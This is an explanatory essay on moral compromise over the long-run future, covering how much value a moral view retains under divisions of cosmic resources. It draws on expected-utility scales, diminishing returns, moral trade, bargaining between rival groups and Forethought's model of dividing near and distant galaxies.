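# How much value is lost when lasting moral disagreements are settled by compromise

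## What counts as value lost to a compromise

A moral compromise settles a disagreement about what matters by dividing, sharing or trading resources, without either side persuading or defeating the other. The study of such compromises draws on axiology, the part of ethics concerned with which outcomes are better or worse, and on bargaining theory, the part of economics that studies how parties with different aims divide what they could gain by agreeing. Much of the recent work concerns the very long run. If people with different moral views divide the resources of space among themselves, and the division lasts, it largely fixes how good the future will be according to each view. The main quantity of interest is how much value people with a given moral view give up, as a fraction of the value of the best outcome they could realistically have had.

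*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) describes a disagreement of this kind. One group wants to preserve humanity and the rest of life on Earth in roughly their present form. The other wants to rearrange matter into whatever has the most moral value, even if that means replacing every living thing. The two groups may never agree, and they have to share one stock of matter and energy. Baum and Owe propose to keep Earth and its surroundings for the preservers and leave the rest of the accessible cosmos to the optimisers. The optimisers would lose Earth's neighbourhood, and Earth's life would lose the chance to spread. But the Milky Way has perhaps 10¹¹ to 10¹² stars and is one of a similar number of galaxies, so Baum and Owe think the optimisers' loss could be extremely small. They also discuss people who want to leave the whole cosmos to its natural processes, for whom the same division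 would be almost a total loss. The size of a loss therefore depends on whose view is used to measure it, and each view needs a scale.

### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for the research group Forethought, provides a suitable scale. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has the value 0. The best feasible future has the value 1, and is defined as one as good as the top 0.01 per cent of futures that could realistically happen, as estimated by a well-informed observer who cannot foresee chaotic processes. The ranking of futures depends on the moral view, so a devout monk and a hedonist will have different best feasible futures, each worth 1 on that view's scale.

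Gambles place everything else. Take some future F, and consider a gamble with a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction. If the gamble is exactly as good as getting F for certain, then the value of F is p:

v(F) = p

A common test case is common-sense utopia, a society within our solar system with a hundred billion people at any one time. They are happy, at peace and free to live nearly as they like, and the natural world has been restored. Someone who considers this society as good as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction gives it a value of 0.8. In one illustration, Forethought gives it a value of 0.8 under two moral views that cap how good things can get, and 0.0001 under a view without a cap.

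It is easy to infer too much from intuitions about such gambles. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) appeals to the common-sense judgement that no future is good enough to justify swapping a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. Most people will probably agree. But on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, this judgement implies only that common-sense utopia is above 0.001. To reach 0.5, it would have to be at least as good as a 50 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 50 per cent chance of extinction, which is much harder to be sure of.

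Futures worth more than 0.5 are called *mostly-great*, and those worth more than 0.9 are called *near-best*. Value doesn't jump at either threshold. Moving from 0.10 to 0.20 is as good, on this scale, as moving from 0.45 to 0.55.

Some futures are worse than extinction and so have negative values. Suppose a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 25 per cent chance of some terrible one is exactly as good as extinction. The terrible future then has a value of −3, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0.

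The *retained fraction* for a view is the value, on that view's scale, of the future that a compromise produces. The *loss* is one minus the retained fraction. For someone who starts from a different zero and a different unit, the retained fraction is

(value after the compromise − value of extinction) ÷ (value of the best feasible future − value of extinction)

and this ratio stays the same however one stretches or shifts the original numbers. One can therefore work out what a single view loses without comparing it with any other view.

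*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* compares three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that could get far more wellbeing from the same resources: everything for humans, everything for the digital minds, or 99.99 per cent for the digital minds and 0.01 per cent for humans. On total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human standpoint, it may be at least 90 per cent as desirable as giving humans everything, because 0.01 per cent of such a future is still many times humanity's present wealth. The first figure is almost entirely arithmetic, but the second is a judgement about how much people would care for wealth beyond that point, and estimates of the value lost depend heavily on such judgements.

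### Loss, gain from agreement and total loss

"Value lost to a compromise" can mean several things, which an invented example helps distinguish. Ana's group wants a modest future and Ben's group wants an expansive one. Under their agreement, Ana's group retains 0.95 and Ben's group retains 0.30. Without an agreement they would have fought, and their prospects would have been worth 0.20 for Ana's group and 0.28 for Ben's.

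| | Retained under the agreement | Value with no agreement | Loss | Gain from agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's group | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Ben's group | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

To measure a group's loss, we compare what it gets under the agreement with what it would get under sole control. By this measure, Ben's group has done badly. Sole control may fall short of the best feasible future, since a group that had everything might waste it. The two benchmarks coincide if the group would use what it had about as well as anyone could.

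The gain from agreeing is how much better the agreement is for each side than the disagreement point, which is what that side gets without a bargain. Economists speak of gains from trade when cooperation leaves both parties better off, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* extends the idea to power struggles between agents with different values. Ben's group gains from the deal and ought to sign it, but still ends up with less than a third of what it hoped for. A group that would otherwise have had almost nothing can also gain a lot and still get a poor result. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) therefore distinguishes between a view's gains from trade and the value of the world, on that view, after trading. It holds that the second is what ultimately matters.

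The total loss is the sum of the losses on every view, here 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.75. It is the only one of the three quantities that needs a common unit across views, and such a unit is hard to find. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) explains that the unit of each person's utility function is arbitrary, so we can't tell from two people's functions alone whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. One old remedy, the zero-one rule, gives everyone's worst option the value 0 and best option the value 1. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules are just as even-handed, such as setting the worst option at 0 and making each person's utilities sum to 1. Adding up losses on the extinction-to-best scale is open to the same objection, since it assumes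 that the step from extinction to the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Forethought calls that choice entirely arbitrary. The total of 0.75 is therefore meaningful only to someone who can defend the common unit.

### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

A person who is 60 per cent confident in one moral theory and 40 per cent confident in another faces a problem like Ana and Ben's, because the two theories rank her options differently and she can't fully satisfy both. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call the problem of comparing theories "formally analogous" to that of comparing people. Both problems involve choosing one outcome when several value functions, each with its own weight, apply to the same outcomes. The weights are shares of resources or bargaining power between people, and degrees of confidence within one person. If a compromise retains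 0.95 of the value according to the first theory and 0.30 according to the second, she can expect to retain 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69, again provided that the two scales share a unit. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, go further and treat an uncertain person's decision as a bargain among internal parts, each committed to a different theory.

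The likeness between disagreeing groups and a morally uncertain person is imperfect. Groups that fail to agree can fight or separate, but it is much less clear what the parts of a person would fall back on. Averaging Ana's and Ben's losses also combines two losses that both happen, to different people. The uncertain person averages over possible losses because she does not know which theory is right, and if one of them is, only the loss on that theory counts in the end. The same policy can still serve both purposes, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* recommends its lopsided split both as a hedge against moral error and as a way to reflect moral pluralism.

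### How value grows with resources

Most of the numbers so far depend on a curve that shows the greatest value people who hold a given view could get from each amount of resources. Its shape differs from view to view. On a linear view, the curve is a straight line, so twice the resources bring twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the usual example, at least at very large scales. With diminishing returns, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. On a bounded view, value cannot exceed some fixed limit, so the curve must eventually flatten.

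A simple family of curves covers the linear case and many degrees of diminishing returns. Let r be a view's share of all available resources, between 0 and 1, and let the retained fraction be

V(r) = rᵃ

The view is linear when a = 1, and returns diminish faster as a gets smaller. The formula assumes that each group spends its share as well as it can by its own standards, and that what the other groups do with their shares is neither good nor bad on its view. The second assumption can fail in real compromises, because some projects are valuable on several views and some groups may deliberately do harm.

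| Share of resources | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 10 per cent | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 90 per cent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A tenth of the resources is thus a disaster on a linear view and a fairly good result when a is 0.1. The formula also gives the share of resources that each threshold requires. On a linear view, a mostly-great future requires half of the resources and a near-best one requires nine tenths. With a = 0.5, the figures are 25 and 81 per cent. With a = 0.1, a tenth of one per cent is enough for a mostly-great future, but a near-best one still requires about 35 per cent. When returns diminish steeply, a small share is enough to avoid a bad result, but the last tenth of value takes most of the resources. The guess that humans could keep 90 per cent of what they care about with 0.01 per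 cent of resources implies an exponent of about 0.011, far lower than any in the table.

A moral view need not follow a power function, and two curves that agree at one share can differ widely at another. Forethought uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as an example of a bounded curve. It rises almost linearly and then levels off. If V(r) = tanh(30r), where 30 is an arbitrary choice, a 10 per cent share retains 0.995, which is higher than any entry for that share in the table. A 1 per cent share retains only 0.29, less than half the figure for the curve with a = 0.1.

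The linear case is the simplest to compute, because the fraction of value retained equals the share of resources. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses this in a toy model where distant galaxies are auctioned. The model assumes that the correct moral view is linear and that most people care only about what happens nearby. The distant galaxies therefore go to B people who pursue the correct view and R rivals who want resources just as much, but for conflicting aims. If all of these buyers are equally rich, the world achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value. With three rivals for each person who pursues the correct view, the fraction is 0.25.

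Because the scale comes from gambles, the curve also determines how a fair split compares with a lottery. Suppose a group can either have half of everything for certain or toss a coin for all of it, and it considers a win for the other side no better than extinction. The toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 whatever the curve, and the certain half is worth 0.5ᵃ. On a linear view (a = 1), the two are equal. With a = 0.5, the half is worth 0.71, so a lottery would need a 71 per cent chance of winning to match it. With a = 0.1, it would need a 93 per cent chance. If a were above 1, the toss would be better, though Forethought regards such views as very implausible.

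Two groups with linear views, for whom twice the resources are worth twice as much, would expect to do as well from a fair lottery for everything as from an even split. The same would be true of a fight that destroyed nothing and gave each side an even chance of winning. Compromise helps such groups only if it avoids waste or finds uses of resources that both value. Groups whose views have diminishing returns have a further reason to share, since each does better with a guaranteed half than with an even chance of everything.

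The shape of the curves also affects the total loss, for anyone who accepts a common unit. When several linear views assign no value to one another's projects, their retained fractions add up to 1 under every division, so every division has the same total loss. The division does affect the total when a linear view is paired with one for which a is 0.1. An even split then produces a total loss of about 0.57, while giving 8 per cent to the second view and 92 per cent to the linear view reduces it to about 0.30.

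### Where the scale gives out

The gambles give consistent numbers only if a view's ranking of prospects meets four conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theory. The view must rank any two prospects as better, worse or equal (completeness). If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles must not change which of them is better (independence).

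Some reasonable views fail one of these conditions. A person may think that a future rich in art and a future rich in friendship can't be compared, so that neither is better and they are not equal. Such a view is incomplete. It gives no single p for some futures, so the loss from a compromise is at best a range. Forethought considers only complete views and concedes that this is a very substantive assumption. A view on which one act of enslavement outweighs any amount of good fails continuity. On that view, no chance of the best feasible future makes up for even a tiny chance of a future that contains such an act, so the future with the enslavement has no place on the scale.

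Another difficulty is that the scale ranks outcomes rather than actions, and a person can hope for an outcome while thinking it wrong to bring it about. She might, for example, rank a gamble above a safe future and still believe that nobody may take it on behalf of everyone else. MacAskill (2025) stresses in *Better Futures* that measuring the value of futures does not require accepting consequentialism, the doctrine that the rightness of an act depends wholly on its results. It also does not require believing in objective moral facts, since an antirealist can instead use the preferences she would have after ideal reflection. He grants that a radical non-consequentialist might have no notion of better or worse outcomes, but suspects that any plausible view of that kind needs a substitute, if only to judge a future with a trillion tortured people worse than one with a billion slightly unhappy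 people.

That is a fair answer for ranking outcomes, but it does not account for prohibitions. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that many deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and rights, forbid redistributing other people's possessions. Suppose a compromise retains 0.95 of the value on such a theory but depends on a forced transfer. The loss of 0.05 measures only the outcome, and people who hold the theory may have to refuse the deal anyway.

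A last objection is to measuring losses as fractions at all. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined converting the accessible universe into matter that produces as much pleasure as possible, except for the Milky Way, which would remain a preserve for humans and animals. He observed that, as a fraction, the result would be nearly as good as converting everything. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, replied that the choice affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean 10²⁴ flourishing beings in place of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compared the appeal to fractions with excusing a murder on the ground that seven billion other people are still alive. A fractional scale is compatible with part of this objection. If value is linear in resources, giving one galaxy to another use loses exactly as much value as the difference between extinction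 and a civilisation that fills only one galaxy. A loss of a billionth is small compared with what remains, but may still be vast compared with anything people have ever had at stake. Whether it is wrong to accept such a loss is a moral question that can't be settled by the size of the fraction. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and objects only to calling it consistent with giving morality great weight.

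## Why little may be lost when moral views want different things

If value is linear in resources and all resources are interchangeable, a group that gets half the resources gets half the achievable value. But people with different moral views often want different things, and each group can then trade what it hardly values for what it values highly. If their wants differ enough, every group may come close to its best feasible future.

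### Moral trade

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries, but he eats meat and thinks that animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight global poverty. Paul gives up a small convenience, and in return several hundred dollars a year go to a cause he cares about. Victoria, who used to give such causes about $100 a year, now gives more than she would for their sake alone, but she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though neither has persuaded the other.

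Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign, the swap doesn't meet this definition, even if they have different moral views and both think it does good, because their different needs are what make it possible. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, she would be trading for moral reasons and the stranger only for profit. Ord counts this as a mixed kind of moral trade.

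People can trade even when they are directly opposed. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to the campaign for it. If the two gifts would cancel out, both should prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each then sees the two gifts together as worth $500 to their own side, and will still accept the deal if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

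The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul really has stopped eating meat. Receipts, occasional checks and deposits that he would forfeit for cheating can help with that. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, since otherwise she is paying for nothing. No contract can establish this, and Paul himself may not know. Moral trade can also distort incentives. Someone indifferent to animals could start eating meat just to be paid to stop. Ord thinks that this could remove much of the benefit in some areas, but that people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. He also warns that a moral trade only has to improve the world according to the people who make it, and that others may think it makes things worse.

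Some moral trades already happen. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched supporters of Al Gore in safe states with supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states, so that each could vote for the other's candidate where the vote would do more good. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc gives an example from conservation in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft from 2025. In 1987 the environmental organisation Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia agreed to protect areas of the Amazon in return. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. But Repledge, a website intended to cancel out opposing political donations in 2012, never completed a trade. Ord suspects legal problems, and Pelc blames a lack of funds.

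Pelc also sets out a formal model of this last kind of trade. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100 to give to their own party or to public parks. If d is the Democrat's gift to the Democrats and r is the Republican's gift to the Republicans, the Democrat's utility is

U = γ(d − r) + α(200 − d − r)

where γ is the strength of the Democrat's partisan commitment and α is the value of a dollar spent on parks. The Republican's utility has the same form. With γ = 2 and α = 0.5, for example, the Democrat gets the following:

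| | Republican keeps the deal | Republican breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat keeps the deal | 100 | −150 |
| Democrat breaks it | 250 | 0 |

If both sides break the deal, all the money goes to the parties, as it would with no deal. Pelc predicts that stronger partisans will find the trade less attractive. In the model, the gain from a deal that both sides keep is always 200α, however partisan they are, but the temptation to cheat and the harm cheating does to the other side grow with γ. Each side does better by cheating whenever γ is greater than α, whatever the other side does. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its convictions, so that its concession looks more generous.

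Most people say they would accept such deals. In Pelc's first survey, of 2,244 Americans, 86 per cent of those who considered a deal between Democrats and Republicans agreed to it, as did 73 per cent of those who considered one between supporters and opponents of abortion rights. In the second, held in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, 83 per cent of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans accepted a similar offer. The money was imaginary, so these figures probably overstate how many people would accept if the money were their own. People with strong views, who are the most likely to donate, were also less willing to accept than moderates (78 against 88 per cent in the second survey).

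Pelc argues that moral disagreement would cause no loss in a hypothetical population where each person cares about only one issue, different from everyone else's, and making deals takes no effort or expense. For example, a vegetarian who doesn't care what software people use and a campaigner for open-source software who doesn't care what people eat can each adopt the other's practice with almost no moral sacrifice. Since everyone in this population would be willing to meet everyone else's one demand, they could do as well by trading as they would if they all agreed.

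Real disagreements are rarely this easy to settle. Pelc thinks that political polarisation makes independent issues harder to find, because opinions on more and more subjects line up with party loyalty. The demands also have to be compatible. One person can avoid both meat and proprietary software, but a star that powers one project usually can't power another. Hybrid goods, which serve two views at once, are the exception. So when people divide up space, the case for optimism depends mainly on their wanting different parts of it.

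### Compromise in place of a contest

Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two groups racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. The winner will be able to impose its values on the whole reachable future. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Each group values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If they fight instead of compromising, and the odds are even, each has an expected value of 50.

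Tomasik suggests a compromise in which the welfarists would remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects that the larger animals can do without. They would keep some animals of every kind, and add robot animals and simulations of wildlife without the suffering. He guesses that the ecologists might consider this about 60 per cent as good as complete victory. Each side would then be certain of getting 60 per cent of the value of complete victory, instead of having an even chance of getting all of it.

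The compromise works because each side can satisfy its most important concerns first. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − w²/100 points when the welfarists get w. The ecologists lose only 1 point when the welfarists gain their first 10, but lose 19 when the welfarists gain their last 10. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight, fighting would give them 80 points on average and the welfarists 20. One standard bargaining rule would instead give the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

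Both groups should prefer these bargains to a fight, but the losses are still substantial. If each group considers defeat no better than extinction, each loses 0.40 of the achievable value in a compromise between equals. In the unequal case the welfarists lose about 0.66. The groups lose this much because they care about the same ecosystems. Groups that want mostly different resources can do better. In another of Tomasik's examples, some agents want to run as many flourishing minds as possible and need stars for energy, while others want to make paperclips and need planets rich in iron and carbon. Both sides gain by swapping planets for stars, whatever each starts with.

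### Dividing space by what each view values

Forethought applies the same idea to galaxies. Suppose most people think common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, while a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians could fill all the other accessible galaxies with whatever produces the most wellbeing. Each group would get nearly the best future it could have had.

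The utilitarians would lose one galaxy, and how much that matters depends on how many galaxies humanity can reach. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay from October 2025, cites a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues in which expanding alien civilisations would leave humanity between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even at the lower number, giving up a typical galaxy would lose only 1/100,000 of the achievable value on a linear view.

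A small group might get most of the galaxies by trading for them. Forethought compares this to a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he could acquire most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, people who care only about what happens near Earth might sell distant galaxies for little in return, as long as few other buyers want them.

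Forethought lists four differences that could make such deals possible even in a technologically advanced society:

- **Place.** Some people value our own solar system more than distant galaxies, while others are indifferent to location.
- **Kind of resource.** Some want rocky planets they can live on, and others want to preserve especially beautiful parts of the cosmos.
- **Timing.** Some want resources soon, perhaps to benefit people who are alive now, while others don't mind waiting.
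- **Attitude to risk.** Nobody may be able to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, and some groups will mind that uncertainty more than others.

Differences in timing are more useful for small exchanges than for dividing the whole future. A patient group can let others use resources early in return for more of them later. *Stratified Utopia* rejects giving everything to ordinary human concerns for the first million years and then to people with more ambitious plans, because people who are content with a small part of the universe may still want that part to last. At the deadline, their descendants would have to make way, and every place they held sacred would pass to someone else. Dividing the universe by place avoids this handover.

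Even groups that want exactly the same resources can have a reason to bargain if one of them is averse to risk. Tomasik imagines an egoist who wants just one immortal copy of herself. She has almost no chance of winning control of everything, but a tiny guaranteed share would give her nearly all she wants. Tomasik compares such a bargain to insurance, which benefits both parties even though only the customer is averse to risk.

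Superficially similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would each probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than from one with each other.

Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make trade easier by enabling binding contracts and providing many AI delegates to look for good deals. Binding contracts would deal with broken promises but do less about the other problems that Ord and Pelc describe. A group could still exaggerate its interest in distant galaxies, or even deliberately develop such an interest, to get something in return for giving the galaxies up.

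### A model with near and distant resources

*Stratified Utopia* includes a small model of a division by place. The essay calls values *mundane* if they concern the near future and physical surroundings and a human-scale amount of resources satisfies them. Examples include raising children and going to parties. It calls values *exotic* if more resources satisfy them further and it does not matter where or when they are satisfied. Maximising total wellbeing is an example. Most people have some values of each kind.

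Let x be the share of near resources that goes to exotic values, and y the share of distant resources that does. The two utilities are

U(mundane) = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U(exotic) = x + 100y

Sole control of everything is worth 101 to either side. If they split both kinds of resources evenly, each side gets 50 + 0.5 = 50.5, half of the maximum. If they then trade until the mundane side has all the near resources and the exotic side has all the distant ones, x is 0 and y is 1, and each side gets 100, which raises the retained fraction from 0.50 to 0.99. The opposite trade would leave each side with 1.

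The result depends on the number 100, which is only an illustration. If each side values its preferred resources k times as much as the other kind, its loss after the trade is 1/(k + 1).

| k | Retained after an even split | Retained after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The outcome is near-best for both sides only if k is greater than 9. Both utilities in the model are linear, so the whole gain comes from the two sides wanting different things. Even a side whose view has no diminishing returns can keep almost everything, as long as no rival wants the same galaxies for another purpose.

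The two sides must also keep wanting different things. If people with mundane values came to value distant resources 100 times as much as near ones, the same division would give them only 1/101 of what they value. *Stratified Utopia* describes several ways this could happen. Someone might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would then have a use for every galaxy. People might also want more galaxies than their neighbours. Against this, the essay argues that status depends more on price than on quantity, since nobody today shows off wealth by owning the greatest possible mass of things. It also suggests that the division might happen early, before people's values change. These are reasonable guesses about psychology, but they are far from secure, and the essay puts the chance of a stratified utopia at only about 5 per cent.

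### Views that object to how others use their share

In the model, neither side cares what happens in the other's territory. Some moral commitments are like this. Pelc describes a Jewish and a Christian colleague who exchange shifts so that each can observe their own holy days, and neither minds that the other observes different ones. Pelc calls such commitments parochial and contrasts them with universalist ones, which concern everyone's conduct. Someone who opposes slavery on universalist grounds wants nobody to be a slave, even in a distant galaxy that belongs to somebody else. Trade between people with universalist commitments can narrow the gap between them, but each would still be better off if the other agreed with them.

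A small change to the model shows how much this can matter. Suppose people on the mundane side think that what the exotic side does with distant resources is bad, and let c measure how bad it would be if the exotic side had all of them:

U(mundane) = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y) − cy

When the mundane side has everything near and the exotic side has everything distant, the mundane side now gets 100 − c. If c is 50, it gets slightly less than half of the achievable value. If c is above 99, it does worse than under the original even split, which gives the exotic side only half of the distant resources. If c is above 100, the mundane side considers the outcome worse than extinction. People who have no use for distant galaxies may therefore still lose most of what they value because of what others do there.

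A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* objected that no compromise is possible between someone who thinks the natural world is full of terrible suffering and someone who thinks life in a fully managed environment would be a kind of torture. The essay's author replied that mundane and exotic values are compatible only because of the values people happen to have, and that exceptions are possible. The author added that people who hold the first view, such as Tomasik, usually care about scale and the far future, so distant resources should matter much more to them than Earth does. The commenter answered that people like Tomasik and people who value nature in itself both exist, so someone will lose out in any future.

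The author answers that someone can lose out without losing much. This is a good answer if wild nature remains only on Earth, because Earth is a minute part of what matters to a person who counts all suffering equally. But people who value nature may want to take ecosystems to other planets, which would make the loss much greater for someone who cares about scale. The author also overlooks that some people care about what happens in every galaxy, not just the ones they control. These include anyone who counts all suffering equally, and the people discussed by Baum and Owe who want to leave the whole cosmos to its natural processes.

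The author acknowledges that conflicts over holy sites are more common. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others if the al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. The essay treats devotion to particular places as a reason for optimism, since believers who want Jerusalem have little use for distant galaxies. But for the same reason, no number of galaxies can make up for losing Jerusalem. When two people have to settle on a single project, Ord suggests a lottery or a payment to whoever gives way. Payment may not help here, because according to Tomasik, people tend to become less willing to compromise when offered money for something sacred, though they are more willing to exchange it for something else sacred. Few places are contested in this way, but a believer who loses one can still lose a large fraction of everything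 she values.

Rights that hold everywhere are a wider problem, because many people believe in them and they apply to every galaxy. The outermost regions that the essay imagines may hold vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria and nobody able to make a choice. The essay suggests barriers that would keep the inner regions from learning about the outer ones. These might protect people who would find the knowledge disturbing, but they do nothing for those who object to what happens there. They also leave people in the inner regions with worse lives than they could have elsewhere, unaware that they have an alternative. The essay proposes moving these people outward when they die, if they would agree to it on reflection.

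A more promising response is to include limits on everyone's conduct in the deal. Tomasik compares suffering computer processes to pollution. People who object to them could give up some stars, and in return the others would use slightly less efficient methods that cause no suffering. Suppose that in the extended model a change of method removes the objection entirely and reduces what the exotic side gets from its galaxies by 5 per cent. The mundane side then retains 0.99 and the exotic side 0.94, however large c was.

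Limits of this kind sacrifice little value when the objectionable practice is only a means to something else, but much more when the practice is part of what the other side values. Tomasik quotes the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, for whom respect for nature includes respect for the painful killing that sustains life. An ecologist who agrees would see a world without predators as missing part of what they value. Common limits also need someone with the power to enforce them everywhere, and a majority with that power could use it against practices that it merely dislikes. Forethought warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban activities that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly.

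## Why most may be lost when value grows in proportion to resources

People who want the Milky Way can easily trade with people who want the other galaxies, because only one side has any use for most of the universe. Trade would be much harder if several groups each wanted as many galaxies as possible for a different purpose. Every group would value every galaxy, so one could gain a galaxy only if another gave up something it wanted. Forethought thinks that if people manage to prevent destructive threats, linear views are the only ones on which trade and compromise would fail to produce a mostly-great future.

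### What a share is worth

On a linear view, each large region of space adds its value to the total regardless of what happens in other regions. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If an ideal society filled the Milky Way and there was nothing of value anywhere else, it would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Lives in that society might still be as good as lives can be. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow.

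Linear views also conflict with the common-sense judgement that we shouldn't give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a tiny chance of a better future, however good that future would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this conflict as one reason to put an upper limit on value. But some views with such a limit are still linear in practice, because everything humanity can do may make up only a very small part of the universe's total value.

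If n groups with different linear views divide all resources equally, and none of them sees any value in what the others do, each retains 1/n of its achievable value. Groups may see some value in their rivals' projects, however. Let r be a group's share of resources, and let s be the average value, on that group's view, of what everyone else does with a unit of resources, as a fraction of the best possible use of that unit. The retained fraction is then

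V = r + (1 − r)s

| s | Retained with a 10 per cent share | Retained with a 50 per cent share |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

A group with a tenth of the resources reaches a mostly-great future if s is above about 0.44. The 1/n result assumes that s is 0, so the pessimistic argument requires showing that s is usually close to 0 or negative.

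The argument also has to assume that people with linear moral views would treat resources linearly. MacAskill and Moorhouse question whether this holds for classical utilitarians, who might care less about filling galaxies than about the chance of creating infinite value, or about making bargains with civilisations too distant to contact or with beings who are simulating our world. They would try the most promising approaches first, so each further galaxy would help them less. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these aims still require a very specific use of resources. This does little to support pessimism about compromise, since a group that controls its own share can use it as specifically as it likes. Their other reply is more relevant. If resources can produce infinite value, then on some ways of representing infinite amounts, utilitarians would still want to produce as much of it as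 possible.

### Why other people's projects may be worth little

A quantity is fat-tailed if extreme values are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. City sizes are an example, since a few cities are many times larger than the typical one. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the value people could get from a unit of resources is probably fat-tailed too. On a linear view, they reason, one arrangement of matter almost certainly yields more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best possible future contains as many copies of it as possible. This arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If very few possible uses of resources are even half as good, people aiming at something else are unlikely to hit on one of them.

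MacAskill and Moorhouse argue mostly by analogy. Wealth, the popularity of creative works and citations of scientific papers are all fat-tailed, and value for money seems to be fat-tailed among consumer goods and global health programmes. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. They suspect both men of exaggerating, but add that the two had very similar brains and that other kinds of minds might be capable of much better experiences. The analogies with wealth and fame are weaker, because growth and competition do a lot to produce those distributions and have no obvious counterpart among kinds of experience.

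A pilot survey gives more direct evidence. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they paid workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk $1.75 each to recall the most pleasurable and most painful experiences of their lives. They discarded 13 of the 110 responses as likely bots or jokes, which left 97. Respondents wrote a short account of their most intense experience of each kind, rated their top experiences on a scale from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times as intense the top experience of each kind was as the second.

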